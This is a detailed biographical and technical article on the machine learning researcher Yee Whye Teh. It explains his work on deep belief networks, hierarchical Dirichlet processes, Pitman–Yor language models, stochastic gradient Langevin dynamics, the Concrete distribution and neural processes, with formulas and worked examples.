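# Yee Whye Teh: career, research and public statements

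## Doctoral work with Geoffrey Hinton and the deep belief network, 1997–2006

Yee Whye Teh is a professor of statistical machine learning at the University of Oxford and a researcher at Google DeepMind. Most of his work concerns probabilistic models, particularly what to do when an exact calculation requires too much computation. He is best known for helping to develop the deep belief network, an early deep neural network that he published with Geoffrey Hinton and Simon Osindero in 2006, and the hierarchical Dirichlet process, a method for finding clusters that several groups of data share.

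Most of the dates below come from *Professor Yee Whye Teh*, a short profile Teh wrote for Oxford's statistics department. His supervisors' names and his DeepMind title come from *Yee-Whye TEH* (2023), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI).

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| to 2003 | Doctorate in computer science, University of Toronto, under Geoffrey Hinton |
| 2003 to about 2005 | Postdoctoral fellow, University of California, Berkeley, under Michael Jordan |
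| about 2005 to 2007 | Lee Kuan Yew Postdoctoral Fellow, National University of Singapore |
| 2007 to 2012 | Lecturer, then reader, Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, University College London |
| since 2012 | Professor at Oxford; also at DeepMind, as a research director by December 2023 |

### The problem of the thesis

Before Toronto, Teh took a mathematics degree at the University of Waterloo. His own publication list up to 2014, the University of Oxford's *Research*, begins with a 1998 paper on automated planning. By 1999 he was writing with Hinton about neural networks that parse images, which was also the subject of his master's thesis the next year. Osindero and Max Welling, who also worked with Hinton, became regular co-authors. Welling was then at the Gatsby Unit in London, and he and Teh later developed stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

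All of this work uses the concepts of likelihood and posterior distribution. The likelihood is the probability, or probability density, that a model assigns to given data. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means adjusting its parameters to make the observed data as probable as possible. The posterior is the probability distribution over a model's unknowns given the data. In the networks Teh studied, the unknowns are mostly hidden units, which are variables the model uses to explain the data but which are not part of the data. For an image of a handwritten digit, the likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the pixels, and the posterior is the distribution over which hidden features are present given those pixels.

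An energy-based model gives every possible input x a number E(x), its energy, and turns energies into probabilities by the rule

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(x′)) over every possible input x′.

In an energy-based model, low energy means high probability. These models are attractive because almost any function can serve as the energy function E. Hinton and Teh (2001) used this flexibility to model data as a product of constraints that a typical data point nearly satisfies. In *Learning Energy-Based Models of High-Dimensional Data*, a talk from the same period, Hinton, Welling and colleagues explained that each violated constraint lowers a data point's probability. The talk's outline lists Teh's name beside the work on learning such constraints from natural images.

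The price is Z. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible states, roughly 10^236, and Z is a sum over all of them. Nor can one simply leave it out, because it changes whenever the parameters change. The slope of the log likelihood with respect to a parameter θ is

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = −∂E(x)/∂θ + ⟨∂E(x′)/∂θ⟩, the average running over inputs x′ drawn from the model.

The first term lowers the energy of the data and is easy to compute. The second raises the energy of whatever the model tends to generate, and estimating it requires samples from the model. Teh's 2003 thesis is titled *Bethe Free Energy and Contrastive Divergence Approximations for Undirected Graphical Models*. An undirected graphical model is a network whose links show which variables are associated, but not which produces which. The title names two ways to avoid computing Z exactly in such a network.

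### Contrastive divergence

Contrastive divergence is Hinton's method, which he defined in a paper he wrote alone, *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002). In it, he thanks Teh, among others, for discussions and credits him with a remark on a side issue.

The standard way to draw samples from such a model is Gibbs sampling, which picks new values for some of the variables given the current values of the rest, then swaps the roles of the two groups, and repeats until the samples no longer depend on the starting point. This can take very many steps, and the estimate is still noisy because the samples come from all over the model's distribution. Hinton instead started at a data point and stopped after one full step, which produces a slightly distorted copy called a reconstruction. The learning rule then lowers the energy of the data point and raises the energy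 of the reconstruction.

One step is enough because, if the model already matched the data perfectly, a sampling step would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Any systematic drift on the first step therefore shows what is wrong with the model, and there is no need to keep sampling until the drift stops. Much of the noise also cancels, because each reconstruction stays close to its original. Hinton compared this to matched pairs in a clinical trial.

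The method takes its name from a difference of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution lies from another. The first runs from the data to the model's distribution, and the second from the one-step reconstructions to the model's distribution. Subtracting them cancels the hard-to-compute average over the model but leaves a further term, which Hinton dropped because in simulations it was small and seldom opposed the other two. The rule used in practice therefore only approximates the slope of the stated objective, and Tieleman's Toronto master's thesis, *Some investigations into energy-based models* (2007), showed that it is not the exact slope of any function. A chain that stays close to the data also cannot detect probability that the model has placed far away. Hinton thought such misplaced probability unlikely when the energy surface is smooth,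 and suggested occasional long sampling runs to find and remove it.

### The Bethe free energy

The other approximation in the thesis title involves no sampling. Physicists define a free energy for a system of this kind, the average energy minus the entropy, and its minimum over all probability distributions equals −log Z. The difficulty has only moved, since the entropy of a whole network is as hard to compute as Z. The Bethe free energy replaces it with an entropy assembled from single units and linked pairs. For a network of on-off units with link weights W_ij and biases b_i, it is

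F = −Σ W_ij ξ_ij − Σ b_i q_i − [Σ H_ij − Σ (z_i − 1) H_i].

Here q_i is the probability that unit i is on, ξ_ij is the probability that i and j are both on, H_ij and H_i are the entropies of a pair and of a single unit, and z_i is the number of neighbours of unit i. The last sum corrects for counting each unit once per link. The formula is exact on a network without loops.

People were already using this approximation, in a sense without knowing it. Belief propagation is an algorithm in which neighbouring units exchange messages about their probabilities until the messages stop changing. It gives exact answers on networks without loops, and engineers had found that it often worked well on networks with them. But in "loopy" belief propagation the messages can cycle forever without settling. In 2000 Jonathan Yedidia and colleagues showed that when they do settle, it is at a stationary point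 of the Bethe free energy.

In 2001, Welling and Teh minimised that function directly in *Belief Optimization for Binary Networks*. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. The first holds the single-unit probabilities q_i fixed and finds the best ξ_ij by solving a quadratic equation, which they proved has exactly one solution in the permitted range. The second changes the q_i slightly in a direction that reduces F. Because both steps reduce F, and F is bounded below, the algorithm must converge to a local minimum.

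The new method was more stable than belief propagation but not clearly more accurate. Welling and Teh compared the two on a 10 by 10 grid, small enough for exact answers, and on a 5 by 5 by 5 lattice, where they used long sampling runs as the reference. They found no significant difference in performance overall, and on the grid the free energies that the two methods reached never differed by more than 0.02. Belief propagation failed to converge when weights were large and biases small, but the new method also gave poor answers there, probably because the Bethe approximation itself breaks down. This is a particular problem for learning, because weights grow as a network learns, and the troublesome average in the likelihood slope is computed with no data holding the units in place, which is where the approximation is weakest.

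### The deep belief network

Teh had left Toronto some time before the paper that made his name with neural network researchers came out. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) gives his address as the National University of Singapore. The paper addresses an old obstacle to networks with many hidden layers, known as "explaining away". Suppose a house jumps, and the possible causes are an earthquake and a truck hitting it, both rare and unrelated. Once you know there was an earthquake, you no longer need the truck to explain the jump, so observing the jump makes two previously independent causes strongly dependent. In a densely connected network with hundreds of hidden causes, this makes the posterior infeasible to compute.

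A restricted Boltzmann machine avoids this problem. It is an energy-based network with one visible layer, one hidden layer and no connections within a layer. Once the visible units are set, the hidden units are independent of one another, so a computer can sample them all at once. This also makes contrastive divergence simple. The change in each weight is proportional to how often the two units it connects are on together when the visible units are set to the data, minus how often they are on together after the brief sampling run. The limitation of the machine is that it has only one layer of features.

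Hinton and colleagues got more layers by stacking:

1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine on the pixels.
2. Freeze its weights and use them to convert every image into a pattern of hidden activity.
3. Treat those patterns as a new data set and train another restricted Boltzmann machine on them.
4. Repeat for as many layers as wanted.

In the finished stack, only the top two layers keep their two-way links, and they act as a kind of associative memory. All the connections below them are directed, so the stack is not a many-layered Boltzmann machine. To generate an image, one runs Gibbs sampling in the top two layers for a long while and then makes a single pass down to the pixels. Hinton (2005), in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, wrote that this hybrid model "was first proposed by Yee-Whye Teh". In the slides of the University of Toronto's *2007 NIPS Tutorial* (2007), he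 headed the stack "Yee-Whye Teh's idea". In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, a conversation with Andrew Ng for the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, he recalled that Teh had realised the whole stack could be treated as a single model.

Most of the other ideas came from Hinton's wider programme. He and Terrence Sejnowski had devised the learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines in the 1980s. Hinton had also developed contrastive divergence, and in his 2002 paper he had already expressed the hope of learning a hierarchy of features greedily, one layer at a time. Teh's observation turned a training procedure into a probability model that he and his co-authors could prove theorems about and fine-tune as a whole.

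The main theorem concerns a lower bound on the log likelihood, which equals the log likelihood at the moment the first layer is frozen. Training the layers above can only raise the bound, so the log likelihood can never drop below its value at that moment. However, the proof requires full maximum likelihood learning, and in practice Hinton, Osindero and Teh used contrastive divergence, which voids the guarantee. The proof is also most convenient with layers of equal size, which theirs were not. Hinton told students in his University of Toronto lectures for *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* that the proof "only applies to unreal cases", so the argument for the method rests on its performance.

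After stacking, the network needs fine-tuning because the lower layers learned their weights before the upper layers existed. The algorithm first separates the upward weights, which infer hidden features from an image, from the downward weights, which generate images. In an upward pass, the network infers features for a real image, and the algorithm adjusts the downward weights to reproduce each layer from the one above. Then the top memory runs for a few sampling steps, a downward pass generates an image, and the algorithm adjusts the upward weights to recover the features that produced it.

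### The digit experiment

The network was tested on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights, with ten label units attached to the top memory. To classify an image, the program switched on each label in turn and chose the one that gave the lowest free energy, using a calculation from Teh and Hinton's earlier work on face recognition. Stacking alone took a few hours per layer and gave an error rate of 2.49%. Fine-tuning on 44,000 images lowered the rate to 1.39%, and further training on all 60,000 lowered it to 1.25%. The whole process took about a week.

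The table gives the rates that Hinton and colleagues reported. In the basic task a method gets no information about which pixels are neighbours.

| Method | Uses image geometry? | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | no | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | no | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation networks | no | 1.51% to 2.95% |
| Nearest neighbour | no | 2.8% to 4.4% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet5) | yes | 0.95% |
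| Support vector machine, shifted extra images | yes | 0.56% |
| Convolutional network, distorted extra images | yes | 0.4% |

So the abstract's claim to beat "the best discriminative learning algorithms" (those trained only to tell classes apart) holds only for the basic task. Even there, the network beat the support vector machine by just 15 images in 10,000. During six more weeks of training, the finished network's error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a range larger than that lead. A year earlier, Hinton had reported the same 1.25% error for the network but 1.0% or 1.1% for the best support vector machines. The network is fairly described as matching the best general-purpose classifiers of the day, while also being able to generate digits on request.

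Matching other methods was enough to attract attention, because most researchers then had little faith in deep networks. The procedure gave every layer sensible starting weights without needing labels. *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets* argued that a label specifies only which of ten digits an image shows, while the image itself contains far more information for fitting the parameters. Others could then use the stacked weights as a starting point for backpropagation, the standard method of training a network by passing its errors backwards through the layers. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Ng attributed much of the resurgence of neural networks from about 2007 to this line of work, and Hinton, who had a stake in it, agreed.

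Researchers largely dropped this kind of layer-by-layer pretraining over the following decade, as larger labelled data sets, faster processors, simpler activation functions and better initial weights made it possible to train deep networks from start to finish by backpropagation. Hinton told Ng that he had later shown that networks with 300 hidden layers would train efficiently given the right starting weights, without a stack of Boltzmann machines. Today's pretraining, such as that of language models, normally trains all the layers together. Teh had already turned to Bayesian statistics at Berkeley, though he and Hinton published together again in 2019, on capsule networks.

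## Bayesian methods at Berkeley, Singapore and University College London, 2003–2012

In Michael Jordan's group at Berkeley, Teh worked mainly on clustering. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what one assumes about the unknowns before seeing any data, and combines it with the likelihood to get the posterior. One difficult unknown in clustering is the number of clusters. A Bayesian nonparametric model does not fix this number in advance and allows for unlimited clusters. Any finite data set uses only some of them, and a larger one may use more.

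Teh, Jordan, Matthew Beal and David Blei worked on a harder version of the problem, in which the data come in groups. For example, the groups might be documents and the clusters topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. An article on university funding might mix an "education" topic with a "finance" topic, while one on university football mixes "education" with "sports". The two articles should share a single education topic, and researchers should not have to specify the number of topics in advance. A short version of their solution, *Sharing Clusters Among Related Groups*, lists Teh's address as Berkeley. He was in Singapore by the time of the full paper, *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Teh, Jordan and colleagues, 2005).

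### The hierarchical Dirichlet process

The Dirichlet process, which the statistician Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973, is a random distribution over an unlimited number of clusters. A base distribution supplies the parameters of each cluster, and a positive number α controls how evenly the clusters share the data. One way to construct the process is to break a stick of length 1 repeatedly. The first cluster's weight is a random fraction of the stick, the second's is a random fraction of what remains, and so on forever. The fractions follow a Beta(1, α) distribution, whose average is 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, the average weights are therefore 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a larger α spreads the weight over more clusters.

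The obvious way to handle several documents is to give each its own Dirichlet process with the same base distribution. This fails when the base distribution is continuous, because two separate draws from a continuous distribution never coincide exactly, so no two documents would ever share a topic. Teh and colleagues got round this by drawing the base distribution itself from a Dirichlet process:

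G0 ~ DP(γ, H)

Gj ~ DP(α, G0) for each group j

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". H is a distribution over all possible topics. G0 is an infinite list of particular topics with weights for the whole collection. Gj is the same list with new weights for document j, so the documents share topics. The number γ controls how evenly the weights in G0 are spread, and a large α keeps each document's weights close to those of the collection.

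A computer cannot store an infinite list, but averaging over G0 and the Gj leaves only a rule for assigning the next word. The paper describes this rule as a chain of Chinese restaurants with a common menu. Each document is a restaurant, each word is a customer and each topic is a dish. Everyone at a table eats the same dish, and several tables can have the same dish.

A new customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or opens a new table with probability proportional to α. If a restaurant has tables of 6 and 4 customers and α = 1, the probabilities are 6/11 and 4/11 for the two tables and 1/11 for a new one. A new table gets an existing dish with probability proportional to the number of tables serving that dish across all the restaurants, or a new dish with probability proportional to γ. If 5 tables serve dish A, 3 serve dish B and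 γ = 1, the new table gets A with probability 5/9, B with probability 3/9 and a new dish with probability 1/9.

If the table of 6 serves A and the table of 4 serves B, the customer eats A with probability 6/11 + (1/11 × 5/9) = 59/99, B with probability 39/99 and a new dish with probability 1/99. The choice of dish for a new table depends on the number of tables serving each dish, not the number of customers, which limits the influence of long documents. With α = 1, a document of 1,000 words fills only seven or eight tables on average.

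This process is only the prior, and Teh and his co-authors used Gibbs sampling to fit the model to real documents. The program removes one word from its table, then multiplies each table's weight under the seating rule by the probability of that word under the table's topic. It reseats the word at random in proportion to the results, and repeats this for every word in the collection, many times. It can also change the dish at a whole table, which moves many words to another topic at once.

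They tested the model on 5,838 abstracts about nematode worms, which contained 476,441 words after they removed very common and very rare ones. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means that predicting each word is, on average, as hard as guessing among 100 equally likely words. They compared the model with latent Dirichlet allocation, an earlier topic model by Blei and others that needs the number of topics in advance. They ran the earlier model with various numbers of topics between 10 and 120, and the hierarchical Dirichlet process did as well as the best of these. On this test, the new model was therefore no more accurate, but it removed the need to search for the right number of topics.

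The hierarchy itself mattered more in a test on 1,447 papers from the machine learning conference NIPS. The task was to predict the words of papers on vision, given up to 80 other vision papers and 80 papers from another section of the conference. Pooling all the papers helped when there were few vision papers to learn from, but with more than 14 it gave worse predictions than ignoring the other section. A three-level model, with a Dirichlet process for the conference, one for each section and one for each paper, gave the best predictions. A model of the vision papers alone did almost as well once it had more than 20 of them.

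The same construction works for sequences. A hidden Markov model explains a sequence by a chain of unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the next state. If the number of states is not fixed in advance, the states must share a set of possible next states, just as documents must share topics. Beal and others had proposed such an "infinite" model in 2002 but had only a heuristic way to fit it, whereas the hierarchical Dirichlet process led to a proper sampler. In a small test on strings of letters from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, with only 20 training sentences, the new model had a lower perplexity than conventional hidden Markov models with any number of states from 1 to 60.

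Although the number of clusters is left open, it still depends on the broad priors that Teh and his co-authors put on α and γ, and on H, which they set by hand. More generally, Hjort, Holmes and colleagues (2026) warned in *Bayesian Nonparametrics*, an introduction they wrote around 2010, that some Bayesian nonparametric methods do not converge on the truth however much data they are given. They also listed uses for hierarchical models with Dirichlet processes, including splitting text into words and identifying who is speaking in a recording. Teh's machine learning tutorial at their 2007 workshop in Cambridge, co-written with Jordan, became a chapter of the book.

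### The Pitman–Yor language model

In Singapore, Teh applied the restaurant idea to language models, which give probabilities for the next word of a text. The usual kind at the time was the n-gram model, which considers only the last n − 1 words, typically two. Even then, most possible three-word sequences never occur in the training text, and maximum likelihood would give every one of them a probability of zero. Engineers therefore "smoothed" the counts, and one of their best recipes was interpolated Kneser–Ney:

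P(w | u) = max(0, c(uw) − d) / c(u) + [d t(u) / c(u)] × P(w | u′)

Here c(uw) is the number of times word w followed context u, c(u) is the number of times any word followed u, t(u) is the number of different words that followed u, and u′ is u without its earliest word. The method subtracts a fixed discount d from every positive count and distributes the freed probability according to the prediction from the shorter context u′. For that prediction, it counts how many different words came before a sequence instead of how many times the sequence occurred. "Francisco" may be a common word, but it gets a low count because it nearly always follows "San". The low count is sensible because "Francisco" is very unlikely after most other words.

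In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model based on Pitman-Yor Processes* (2006), Teh showed that this recipe approximates a Bayesian model. The Pitman–Yor process, named after the probabilists Jim Pitman and Marc Yor, adds a discount d to the Dirichlet process. A table with c customers attracts the next one in proportion to c − d, and a new table opens in proportion to θ + d × (number of tables), where θ replaces α. For the same tables of 6 and 4, with θ = 1 and d = 0.5, the probabilities become 5.5/11, 3.5/11 and 2/11, so a new table is twice as likely as before. With an unlimited vocabulary, the number of different words in a text of T words grows in proportion to T^d, compared with log T under a Dirichlet process. This suits natural language, in which a few words are very common and many are rare.

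In Teh's model every context is a restaurant and every word is a dish. The base distribution for "cup of" is the distribution of words after "of", whose own base is the distribution of words with no context at all. Given a seating arrangement, the probability of the next word is

P(w | u) = [c(uw) − d t(uw)] / [θ + c(u)] + [θ + d t(u)] / [θ + c(u)] × P(w | u′)

where t(uw) is the number of tables serving w in restaurant u and t(u) is now the total number of tables there. Set θ to 0 and allow each word only one table per restaurant, and this becomes the Kneser–Ney formula exactly. It also explains the strange counts. Each new table sends one customer to the parent restaurant to fetch a dish, so if every word has a single table, the parent restaurant counts the different contexts in which the word occurred.

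One earlier explanation of Kneser–Ney treated a variant of it as an approximation to a maximum-entropy model, but Teh pointed out in his technical report *A Bayesian Interpretation of Interpolated Kneser-Ney* that the maximum-entropy model predicted text less well than the variant. His own model did better than interpolated Kneser–Ney when he fitted it properly. He credited Sharon Goldwater and colleagues with independently noticing the link between the two. He also built on a 1994 language model by David MacKay and Linda Peto, which had the same kind of hierarchy but used Dirichlet distributions.

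These are the perplexities for three-word sequences, after training on about 14 million words of Associated Press news:

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical Dirichlet model | 140.5 |
| Interpolated Kneser–Ney | 116.7 |
| Pitman–Yor model, fully Bayesian | 114.3 |
| Modified Kneser–Ney (several discounts) | 113.6 |
| Pitman–Yor model, discounts and strengths tuned on held-out text | 113.2 |

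The large drop from the first row shows how much the discount matters. The model performed about as well as the engineers' best method. Only the tuned version outperformed state-of-the-art methods, and only by 0.4, though Teh concluded that the model outperformed them. Fitting the Bayesian model also took about an hour and a half, compared with ten minutes for Kneser–Ney. The paper's more lasting contribution is probably its explanation of why a successful engineering method works.

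### The sequence memoizer

At the Gatsby Unit, Teh and several colleagues removed the limit on context length. In their model, described in *A stochastic memoizer for sequence data* (Wood, Archambeau and colleagues, 2009), the next symbol can depend on everything before it. A naive implementation needs a restaurant for every context of every length, so their number grows with the square of the text's length. But most of these restaurants have only one child, because a long context has usually occurred only once. When θ = 0, a chain of Pitman–Yor processes collapses into a single one whose discount is the product of the discounts along the chain. A program can therefore skip the restaurants in between, and time and memory grow only in proportion to the text's length.

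The 2009 paper reported that the model achieved state-of-the-art results in language modelling. A model that predicts well can also compress well, because a symbol with predicted probability p takes about −log2 p bits to store. *Lossless compression based on the Sequence Memoizer* (Gasthaus, Wood and Teh, 2010) used the model to compress text. *Improvements to the Sequence Memoizer* (Gasthaus and Teh, 2010) then presented a representation that needed less memory.

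During the 2010s, neural networks displaced this line of language models. The memoizer shares information only between contexts that end in the same symbols, whereas a neural network represents words as vectors, so what it learns about one word carries over to similar words. Teh's 2006 experiments used the same news text that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had used for an early neural language model in 2003.

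### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Gibbs sampling and its relatives had a practical drawback: each pass went through the whole data set. Meanwhile, people who trained models by optimisation were updating their parameters after looking at a small random batch. Teh, who co-chaired the AISTATS conference in 2010, worked with his old co-author Max Welling on combining the two approaches. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Welling and Teh (2011) proposed this update for the parameters θ at step t:

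Δθ_t = (ε_t / 2) × [∇ log p(θ_t) + (N/n) Σ ∇ log p(x_i | θ_t)] + η_t, where η_t ~ N(0, ε_t)

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the parameters, p(θ) is the prior, and the sum runs over a batch of n examples out of N. The factor N/n scales the sum over the batch up to estimate the sum over all the data. For a batch of 100 from a million examples it is 10,000, and without it the posterior would be as wide as if there were only 100 examples in total. Without the last term, the noise η_t, the rule is ordinary stochastic optimisation and moves towards the single most probable setting of the parameters. The noise keeps the parameters moving, so that over time they visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

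The variance of the added noise has to equal the step size ε_t, and the step size has to shrink. The random choice of batch also produces noise, but it has the wrong size and shape, and its variance is proportional to ε_t². If the step size falls tenfold, the variance of the added noise falls tenfold and that of the batch noise falls a hundredfold, so the added noise eventually dominates. Small steps also make it safe to skip the accept-or-reject test that normally corrects such a sampler, which requires all the data. Welling and Teh required the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the parameters can travel any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum. A typical choice is ε_t = a(b + t)^(−c), with c above 0.5 and at most 1.

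The method thus begins as an optimiser and gradually becomes a sampler, with no change to the formula. On a data set of 32,561 records, with batches of 10, its accuracy levelled off within one pass through the data. In a test on magnetic recordings of brain activity, it produced 500,000 samples in 800 seconds, while a standard Langevin sampler with the accept-or-reject test took 9,000 seconds to produce 100,000. The two gave very similar posteriors. But this comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because successive samples are more alike when the steps are small, and the number of samples is a poor measure of how much of the posterior they cover.

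Critics can object that the method is slow or that its answers are biased. Welling and Teh partly conceded that it is slow. By their estimate, crossing the posterior takes on the order of N/n steps, which in the example above means 10,000 steps and a full pass through the million examples. They wrote that the method was "not a silver bullet" and that it slows further as the steps shrink. They argued only informally that the method converges and left a solid proof to later work.

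In *Consistency and Fluctuations for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2016), Teh, Alexandre Thiery and Sebastian Vollmer proved that the bias does vanish with shrinking steps. The best achievable mean squared error after T steps falls as T^(−2/3). If the step size shrinks as t^(−a), with a below one half, the total distance explored grows as T^(1−a), so the variance of an estimate falls as T^(−(1−a)). The bias from taking finite steps falls as T^(−a), so its square falls as T^(−2a). The variance and squared bias balance at a = 1/3. The 2011 paper's conditions require a faster decay, so following them shrinks the steps too fast to achieve the best rate.

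An ordinary sampler's mean squared error falls as 1/T. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes an ordinary sampler 100 times as many steps and the Langevin method 1,000 times as many. The Langevin method is therefore slower per step, and the gap widens as the required precision increases. But with batches of 100 from a million examples, each of its steps needs only a ten-thousandth of the data, so it can take many more steps before losing its advantage. The rate leaves out constant factors, which batch noise can make large.

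In practice, many users stop shrinking the step size at some point, which leaves some permanent bias. In a companion paper of 2016, Teh, Vollmer and Konstantinos Zygalakis calculated the size of this bias and derived a partial correction. Chen et al. (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, instead changed the dynamics by giving the parameters momentum, which lets them explore more widely than a random walk. They found that the simplest version could be arbitrarily bad, and added friction to counteract the batch noise.

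Welling and Teh presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In July 2021, the conference gave their paper its Test of Time Award, according to Teh's research group at Oxford (OxCSML, 2021).

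## Posts, collaborators and methods at Oxford and DeepMind since 2012

Teh's first large project at Oxford continued his Bayesian work. A European Research Council grant of €1,918,092 funded it from May 2014 to April 2019, according to *BIGBAYES*, a copy of the EU's grant record. He planned to make Bayesian nonparametric models practical for large and complicated data sets, particularly in language and genetics. His interests had shifted by the end, and the final summary in the EU's CORDIS research database, *Rich, Structured and Efficient Learning of Big Bayesian Models*, lists the merging of Bayesian nonparametrics with deep learning among the project's most exciting developments.

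In April 2016 Teh became one of the first Faculty Fellows of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. Fellows kept their university posts and spent part of their time on the institute's work. University College, Oxford, where he was tutorial fellow in statistics, announced the appointment in *Turing Institute appoints Fellow*.

He probably joined DeepMind in 2016 or early 2017. The college's announcement lists his other posts but not DeepMind, whereas his paper on the Concrete distribution, which appeared at a 2017 conference, gives DeepMind as his affiliation. *Big tech firms' AI hiring frenzy leads to brain drain*, a November 2017 article by the Guardian's science editor (Sample, 2017), named Teh among prominent academics who had taken posts at DeepMind, but did not quote him. Teh kept his Oxford chair, so he is not a clear case of a professor lost to industry.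 OxCSML, his Oxford research group, lists DeepMind as a funder of its work on deep and probabilistic machine learning.

Sources disagree about his title at DeepMind, but "research director" is better supported than "research scientist". SCAI called him a research director in December 2023 and said he led the Data-Efficient and Bayesian Learning team. Several Oxford pages, including his own home page, list him as a research scientist, but they are undated, and the phrase may just describe the kind of work he does.

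Teh also co-directs the Oxford unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI research centres, and the network's programme on robust machine learning, the latter with Chris Holmes and Sami Kaski. He was programme co-chair of the AISTATS conference in 2010 with Michael Titterington and of the ICML conference in 2017 with Doina Precup. Programme chairs run a conference's peer review and decide which papers to accept. He has been an associate editor of six journals, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Bayesian Analysis*. He gave the Breiman Lecture at NIPS in 2017, on "Bayesian Deep Learning and Deep Bayesian Learning", and a Medallion Lecture of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics in 2019.

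### The Concrete distribution

Some neural networks have to make a discrete choice partway through a calculation, such as which of ten categories an image belongs to. This is a problem for backpropagation, which relies on calculating how much the final error would change if a parameter changed slightly. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves a sampled choice unchanged, and occasionally changes it to a different one. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the choice changes.

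The usual solution was the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, which samples choices at random and raises the probability of those that turn out well. It gives the right slope on average, but individual estimates can be very noisy. Continuous variables allow a better method. To draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a program can draw Z from a standard normal distribution and compute μ + σZ. Z does not depend on the parameters, so the program can calculate the slope with respect to μ and σ as it would for any other formula.

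Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, found a counterpart for discrete choices. They started from an old sampling method, the Gumbel-Max trick. Suppose there are n options with positive weights α_k, and option k should come up with probability α_k / Σα_i. For each option, draw a random number U_k between 0 and 1 and compute G_k = −log(−log U_k), which follows a Gumbel distribution. Then pick the option with the largest log α_k + G_k. This gives exactly the right probabilities and keeps the randomness separate from the parameters, but picking the largest still involves a jump. Maddison and his co-authors replaced that step with a smooth one:

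X_k = exp((log α_k + G_k) / λ) / Σ exp((log α_i + G_i) / λ), where the sum runs over all options i.

The output is a set of n positive numbers that add up to 1, and the temperature λ controls how close they come to a clear choice. For example, weights of 2, 0.5 and 1 give three options probabilities of 57%, 14% and 29%. If the Gumbel noise happens to be 0.3, 0.1 and 1.5, the third option wins this draw, and the formula gives:

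| Temperature λ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

As the temperature λ approaches zero, the output becomes a discrete choice. At any temperature, each option has exactly its original probability of receiving the largest number. A network can therefore train with the smooth version and switch to discrete choices afterwards, using the same parameters.

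The temperature, λ, is difficult to set. A very low temperature makes the slopes noisy again, while a high one can let the network learn to rely on in-between values such as 0.35, which are no longer available when the real choices return. Maddison and colleagues proved that, for n options, the distribution has no peak at such values if λ is at or below 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for three options. They offered this only as a cautious guideline and found the best temperature by experiment.

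They tested the method on models of handwritten digits and letters with hundreds of hidden on-off units, against the best score-function methods of the time. The results, measured by negative log likelihood (lower is better), were mixed. On digits, with one hidden layer and 50 samples per training step, the Concrete method scored 88.5 against 89.3 when the links between layers were nonlinear, but 104.3 against 98.8 when they were linear. In a second task, predicting the bottom half of a digit from the top half, it did better with one or five samples per step and worse with 50. Its clearest advantage was that it worked in standard software without special code.

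Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) independently derived the same formula in the same month, in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. They started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, whereas Maddison and colleagues kept it fixed. Jang and colleagues also proposed a variant for programs that cannot use in-between values even in training. It makes a discrete choice in the forward pass and uses the smooth formula only to compute gradients. Maddison and colleagues replaced the discrete probabilities in the training objective with the density of the smooth distribution, which keeps the objective a valid lower bound on the smoothed model's log likelihood. Jang and colleagues gave up that guarantee and found that training worked anyway. Both groups' names for the method are still in use. By 2020 the method was widely used and built into Google's TensorFlow software, according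 to *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020).

### Neural processes

An ordinary neural network learns one function from many examples. Teh and his DeepMind colleagues wanted a network that could take a few points from a new function, predict the rest of it and estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. Statisticians already had a tool for this, the Gaussian process, a Bayesian nonparametric model that defines a probability distribution over functions. But its standard form takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, so ten times as many points take a thousand times as long. The user also has to choose a formula, called the kernel, for how similar the function's values should be at any two inputs.

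Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, had a network learn these assumptions from data. It makes a prediction in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns each known point (x_i, y_i) into a vector r_i.
2. The program averages these vectors into a single summary, r = (r_1 + … + r_n) / n.
3. The summary sets the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the program draws a random vector z.
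4. A decoder network takes z and any new input x and predicts the value y there.

Each draw of z produces a whole curve, and the spread across many draws gives the error bars. The curves agree where the known points tightly constrain the function and diverge elsewhere. Averaging gives the same result whatever the order of the points, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of known points plus the number of predictions.

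The network must train on many functions, because a single one would not teach it how functions vary. For each function, it receives some points and predicts others. The objective rewards accurate predictions and penalises large differences between the distribution of z the network infers from the given points and the one it infers from all the points. The conditional neural process, an earlier version from the same year, had no z, so it could give an error bar at each point but could not generate different complete curves.

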